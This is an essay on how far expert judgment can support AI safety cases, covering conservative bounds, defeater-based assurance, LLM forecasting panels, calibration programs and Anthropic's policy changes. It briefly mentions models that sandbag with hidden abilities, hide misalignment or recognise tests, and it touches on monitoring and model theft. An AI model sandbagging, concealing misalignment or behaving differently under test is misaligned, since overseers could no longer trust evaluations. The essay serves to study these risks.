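Assessors can learn which direction of error is dangerous from a mechanism or a track record. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the air understood the mechanism, so they knew to exaggerate the reactions. The doctors who suppressed extra heartbeats needed a trial to learn that treatment was the more dangerous choice. Without either, an assessor can choose a high number but can't know whether it is cautious.

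### Derived bounds and widened guesses

A physical limit can set a bound that doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about a system. Suppose an AI model takes up a terabyte, and the only connection out of the data center carries one megabyte per second. Stealing the model over that connection takes at least 11 and a half days, whether the thief is an amateur or the model itself. The bound could fail if there were another way out or if the thief could compress the data, but an engineer can investigate both.

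Measured data can also provide a bound. If software passes 4,602 tests, its failure probability is below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence, as Bishop and colleagues explain. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. Most of the remaining doubt may be about these assumptions. If there is a 5% chance that one of them is wrong, confidence in the bound falls to about 94%, and by the formula the worst-case failure probability is about 6%. The company can reduce this doubt by checking the assumptions, but not by running more tests of the same kind.

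A conservative bound is still a guess when an expert gets it by padding a point estimate, as in "I think the risk is one in 10,000, so let's say one in 1,000 to be safe." The factor of ten comes only from the expert's sense of how wrong the first number might be, which is what people with overly narrow ranges misjudge. An expert who has missed a whole way for the system to fail doesn't know how much to add for it. One in 1,000 may still be a better guess than one in 10,000.

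Forecasters can derive such a margin from records of past errors. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* proposes using the errors in old measurements and forecasts to decide how much to widen the ranges on new ones, including estimates of the risk from global warming. If past energy forecasts gave ranges that were four times too narrow, a forecaster has a reason to make new ranges four times as wide. That reason is only as good as the reference class, and nobody has a collection of past forecasts of AI catastrophes with known outcomes.

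A listener can often tell the two kinds of bound apart by asking the expert what would make the bound fail. The data center engineer can name a second connection, and the software tester can name unrealistic tests. If the expert can say only that the true number might be higher than expected, the bound is probably a widened guess.

Making a bound wider also makes it less useful. "The risk is at most 100%" can never be wrong, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a model. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) examines a similar dilemma for physicists who set the official values of physical constants, who have to decide whether their stated uncertainties should favor safety or precision.

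### Does worst-case reasoning forbid everything?

Almost any new technology can look disastrous if one assumes the worst about everything nobody has ruled out. A company that reasoned this way might never release anything. By the same reasoning, it could not safely hold a model back either, since in the worst case the delay would prevent the discovery of a cure for the next pandemic. If every option has an unacceptable worst case, worst-case reasoning can't help the company choose between them.

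Conservative Bayesian inference can produce a bound that seems too pessimistic for the evidence. Suppose an assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges, and the software then fails once and succeeds a million times. The worst-case probability that it will handle the next emergency correctly is zero. The method gets this result by putting all the probability of the better range on a perfect system, which the failure rules out. That leaves only the worse range, which includes systems that almost always fail. A million successes would be extremely unlikely for such a system, but the assessor's stated beliefs leave no other explanation.

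Salako and Muhammad call the objection that the method is too conservative "misguided". They reply that the method can only be as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. It assumes the worst case that fits what the assessor is willing to defend, not the worst imaginable case. A strange answer shows the assessor which belief they have left out. If they have good reason to believe that the software is very reliable but not perfect, saying so removes the absurd result.

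This reply works well when more evidence or other safeguards are available. At Sizewell B, the engineers could point to a backup system, accept a looser bound for the software and test it afterwards, and the reactor went into operation. In the example with a starting confidence of 99%, a single passed test cut the worst case by more than two-thirds. Such caution gives people a reason to collect evidence and to design systems that need only modest claims.

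The objection is stronger for very small risks. We would need about 30 million independent tests without a failure to support a limit of one in ten million directly with 95% confidence. Some aircraft systems have to meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone can convincingly claim high confidence in such figures. A regulator who insisted on the worst case would have grounded these aircraft, but they fly anyway, and flying has turned out to be very safe.

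But the regulator could only learn this from a long record of flights, in which society could survive the accidents and investigators could find their causes. Someone who approves a potentially catastrophic AI model without such a record may also be right. The worst-case calculation shows how much of the claim "at most one in ten million" still depends on trusting the person who makes it, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

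A decision-maker can take this into account without demanding certainty. British nuclear operators must make risks as low as reasonably practicable, so they can stop when further reductions would cost far too much. After Sizewell B, members of a government advisory group on software suggested a companion rule that operators should also be as confident as reasonably practicable that they had achieved the required level of safety. When Bishop and colleagues wrote their paper, the industry had not formally adopted the rule, although its safety principles had begun to require software checks by people independent of the supplier.

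## What can experts still contribute when they have neither ground?

An expert with no checked record on similar systems and no detailed understanding of how this one works can still notice something everyone else has missed. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review that found a missile defense system might launch a missile by accident. The reviewers didn't need a track record for this to matter, because the engineers could look at the fault themselves. Someone involved thought the reviewers found it partly because they weren't trying to confirm the system was safe.

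Experts can still give reasons that point listeners to something they can check. Listeners can't check a verdict such as "this system is safe" in the same way, so its weight depends on how often the expert's verdicts are right. The question of what neutrons do to lithium-7 would have been just as valuable to the designers of Castle Bravo from a student as from a Nobel laureate.

Once someone has confirmed a flaw, it no longer matters who found it. But checking takes time, so a company that receives 500 objections may use the experts' track records to decide which to check first. Laypeople may need another expert to do the checking.

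But an expert who looks for flaws and finds none has only given another verdict, and its weight depends on how often the expert catches real flaws. If reviewers miss half of all serious flaws, a clean review is at most twice as likely when the work has no serious flaw as when it has one.

### Turning "I am confident" into claims that can fail

Suppose an expert at an AI company says, "I am confident that we could stop criminals from using our model for a new kind of cyberattack before they did serious damage." Nobody can test this as it stands. Barrett and colleagues work through a hypothetical safety case with a more precise claim: the company will detect any new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They divide this claim into three smaller ones and give each an invented level of confidence. The last column of the table gives possible tests for them.

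| Claim | Confidence | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 60% | Outsiders stage unfamiliar attacks and count how many the company notices in time |
| The company revises its safety case within five days of detection | 90% | The company times a rehearsal with a made-up attack |
| The company takes the model offline within one day if the safety case no longer holds | 80% | The board orders an unannounced shutdown |

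The three periods add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues state this as a separate assumption, so a reviewer can ask, for example, who would be on duty during a holiday.

Seven days might still be too long. The safety case therefore also claims that a new type of attack using AI would cause no more than $1 billion of damage in that time, because no earlier new type of attack caused more than that in the week after its detection. Attacks by people without advanced AI may be a poor reference class. Critics can now raise that objection, which they couldn't do when the expert had only expressed confidence.

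Anthropic now presents some of its verdicts in a similar form. Its August 2026 risk report bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight numbered claims and lists the main limitations. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it, though each by itself supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four arguments with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 81 if they were independent, but only 3 if they all depended on the same assumption. One assumption Anthropic lists, that its models don't recognize tests more often than it believes, could affect several of its arguments.

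### Defeaters and the arithmetic of small doubts

Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, in their example. Developers first set out a logical argument that the system is safe. They and others then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that could undermine the argument. Finally, the developers decide whether they can accept any remaining risks.

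A defeater can be evidence that a claim is false, such as an attack that nobody noticed for months. It can also be a fault in the evidence, such as incomplete records of a shutdown drill. Even a well-documented drill may not support the claim if staff would ignore the procedure when a real shutdown would cost the company money. Until someone answers a defeater, Assurance 2.0 treats the claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, whatever probability the experts gave.

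Developers want their system to pass, so they may not look very hard for reasons to doubt its safety case. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the team begin by imagining that the safety case has failed and asking why. Other people in the company should then look for flaws, followed by people outside it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the opposite biases of the defense and the prosecution partly cancel out. The comparison is less reassuring if the company decides which evidence the outsiders can see.

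They leave open whether answering a defeater should make people more confident than they were before anyone raised it. It probably should if the challengers searched hard for flaws, because a bad argument would have been less likely to survive.

The claim about seven days has seven components. Three are the confidence levels in the table, and the other four are assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims and the claims to each other. If the components are independent, multiplying the confidence in each gives the confidence in the whole, which is only about 20% with the invented figures. A more cautious method, which works however the doubts are related, adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts add up to more than 100%, so this method supports no confidence in the claim.

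The earlier figure of about 99.3% comes from asking how much confidence, p, each component needs for the whole to reach 95%:

multiplying: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27%

adding up the doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.29%

If the experts were only 98% confident in each component, multiplying would give 87% for the whole. Predictions that people make with 90% confidence often come true only 70% of the time, so probably no one can tell 98% from 99.3% by intuition. The fragment is also only a small part of a full safety case.

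This arithmetic gives more thorough arguments lower totals, because splitting an argument into smaller steps adds doubts even if the steps are easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put little weight on the absolute figures and recommend using them for comparisons. In the example, raising the confidence in detection from 60% to 90% would raise the total from 20% to 30%, while making the five-day revision certain would raise it only to 22%. The company should probably work on detection first, even if 20% is a poor estimate of the total.

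People who work with safety cases are mostly skeptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

### Can language models play the experts?

Someone still has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried using 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts in a Delphi procedure. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the panel's answers and estimated again. The procedure ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies that had changed their answers less.

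The panel answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, partly because its probabilities were less extreme. That is more of a track record than most human safety panels have, but it covers general forecasting questions rather than safety cases. Good calibration also doesn't show that a panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

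The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about a cyber safety case was justified. Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, and the standard deviation of the results was only four to seven percentage points. The answers are therefore reproducible, but all 50 copies learned from the same data, so they can share an error that recurs in every run. Giving more weight to copies whose estimates don't change can't correct this.

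The panel gave seven of the eight doubts a probability between 62% and 73%, which is a reason for caution about the estimates. The doubts may be about equally likely, or the panel may give roughly two-thirds to any doubt that sounds reasonable. Researchers could find out by adding some doubts they know to be unfounded. If these also received about two-thirds, the estimates would be useless for deciding which doubts to investigate.

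Such tests are easier with language models than with busy specialists, because a panel of models can answer thousands of questions whose answers the researchers know. The answers must not be in the models' training data, and a new version of a model would need new tests.

### Building a record on purpose

Human assessors could also deliberately build a track record. Before a test, each would write down a probability for a precise result, such as "the model will complete fewer than ten of these 50 hacking exercises", and send it to someone outside the company. Assessors should be able to enter any percentage, as METR suggested for staff surveys.

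These forecasts would show how well the assessors predict test results, but not whether they can recognize a dangerous model. Testing that requires seed questions, like those in Cooke's method, about models whose properties the organizers know. Researchers could give some models a hidden ability, as in the studies of sandbagging, and mix them with harmless ones. The assessors shouldn't know how many models are dangerous or what their colleagues have answered. The organizers should fix the scoring rules in advance and publish every score, including those of people who do badly or drop out.

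A program like this could detect ordinary overconfidence quickly. Suppose each assessor makes 50 independent forecasts with 90% confidence, and the organizers flag anyone who is wrong ten times or more. They would flag 96% of assessors whose forecasts come true only 70% of the time, but 2% of those who are well calibrated. If many of the forecasts concerned the same model, the organizers would need more forecasts.

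Measuring a low false-assurance rate takes longer. To support a rate of 5%, assessors would have to examine 59 dangerous models without missing one. At the 32 hours per model that testers in the sandbagging study first spent, a team of four could examine those 59 and as many harmless models in about 24 weeks. Judging by that study, the team would probably miss at least one, but the company would at least learn how often its assessors miss something. The main obstacle may be making 59 dangerous models different enough to count as independent cases.

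Even a perfect score might not carry over to the next generation of models or to faults that nobody built in on purpose.

No such program can check estimates of very rare catastrophes within months. Suppose one expert puts the risk at one in 10,000 per model per year and another puts it at one in 100. Ten models operating for ten years would avoid a catastrophe 99% of the time if the lower estimate were right and 37% of the time if the higher one were. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore favor the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 2.7.

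AI companies have begun to publish some predictions that outsiders can follow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's public reward program combined. Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" that it could meet this goal by January 1, 2027, and it reported success in October 2026. But one success can't show how often Anthropic meets its goals when it expresses "moderate confidence", and the company chose this goal and graded the result itself.

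An outside body could collect many such predictions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that funders pay for public assessments of AI auditors' quality, and that governments set up an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Such a body could use scores on seed models to assess auditors.

### Using doubt as a reason for caution

A company can also act on its experts' doubts without knowing how reliable the experts are. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

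Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did better than earlier models on tasks such as acquiring a virus. Several outside testers also said it performed differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic hadn't determined that Opus 4 crossed its threshold for stronger safeguards, but it adopted them as "a precautionary, provisional action".

The safeguards included programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make it harder to steal the model. The company expected the filters to block some legitimate requests and use extra computing power. It could remove the new protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

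Precaution made sense because unnecessary safeguards would have been fairly cheap. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage, they are worthwhile when the probability of that damage is above one in 1,000. The experts needed to show only that the probability might be above this level, not that the model was dangerous.

"We cannot rule it out" would be useless if experts said it about every model. But Anthropic ruled out the need for the new safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4, which it released alongside Opus 4, and for even stricter protection on Opus 4. Its conclusions therefore differed between models, although nobody has measured how often they were right.

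#### Who has to prove what?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below each threshold for ordinary safeguards to be sufficient. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". An expert's unsupported confidence was not supposed to be enough to avoid the stronger safeguards.

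This became harder to apply to AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it also published a report on the model's sabotage risk so it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

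Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), treats the demand for a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is under control mainly as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. For other risks, it mainly promises to publish regular risk reports and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument from itself and delay development if necessary. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own, it promises to match its competitors' overall precautions.

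Doubt about a threshold automatically led to stronger safeguards under the old policy, but the new one often only requires Anthropic to disclose the doubt and weigh it against the benefits. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision, so more depends on their judgment.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, find this largely convincing. They add that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting it had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The old policy also had an escape clause, so it was less strict than many readers believed. But Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that outsiders still have to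 rely largely on its own reports.

Anthropic has continued to take precautions that the new policy leaves to its discretion. On November 10, 2026, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had judged its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

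### Should unsupported confidence count for nothing?

Some people think relying on expert judgment is unavoidable. Somebody has to decide whether to release a model, and a company that ignores its experts because they have no track record will leave the decision to executives who have no track record either and know less about the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more information can't remove the need for experts.

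Others think unsupported confidence has no place in a safety case. A company can nearly always find a confident expert, and if the expert's confidence is enough, the company has less reason to collect evidence. PCAST took a similar view of forensic examiners who had never measured their errors. Brundage and colleagues partly agree. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, and they want independent auditors to examine the confidential evidence.

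An expert's opinion is usually still some evidence, even without a track record or mechanistic understanding behind it. In the earlier example, the opinion of an expert with a 50% chance of being informed lowered the estimated risk from 20% to about 11%. If the company would accept a 15% risk that a new internal tool will waste its programmers' time, it could reasonably adopt the tool on the word of an expert like this. The expert's opinion could also help it choose which of two models to test first.

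But if the company will accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophe, neither 20% nor 11% is low enough. Excluding the expert's confidence from the safety case then leads to the same decision as including it at its proper weight. Excluding it also prevents the company from giving it too much weight, much as judges exclude unreliable testimony that might still be slightly informative. Under such a rule, however, the company will sometimes hold back a model that an expert correctly believed to be safe.

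The rule should not apply equally to warnings and reassurances. In the earlier example, the same expert's warning raised the estimated risk from 20% to 64%, so a company that ignored it would discard much stronger evidence than if it ignored the reassurance.

Experts can still write the claims, look for defeaters and design the tests, so excluding their confidence as evidence doesn't have to leave decisions to less informed people. Executives or regulators then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which isn't a purely technical question.

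Some experts may know something they can't yet explain, as the neonatal nurses did, and a strict rule would exclude this knowledge. But if an assessor has a bad feeling about a model, a company can question them, as researchers questioned the nurses. It can ask which of the model's answers caused the feeling, then run more tests like the ones that produced those answers.
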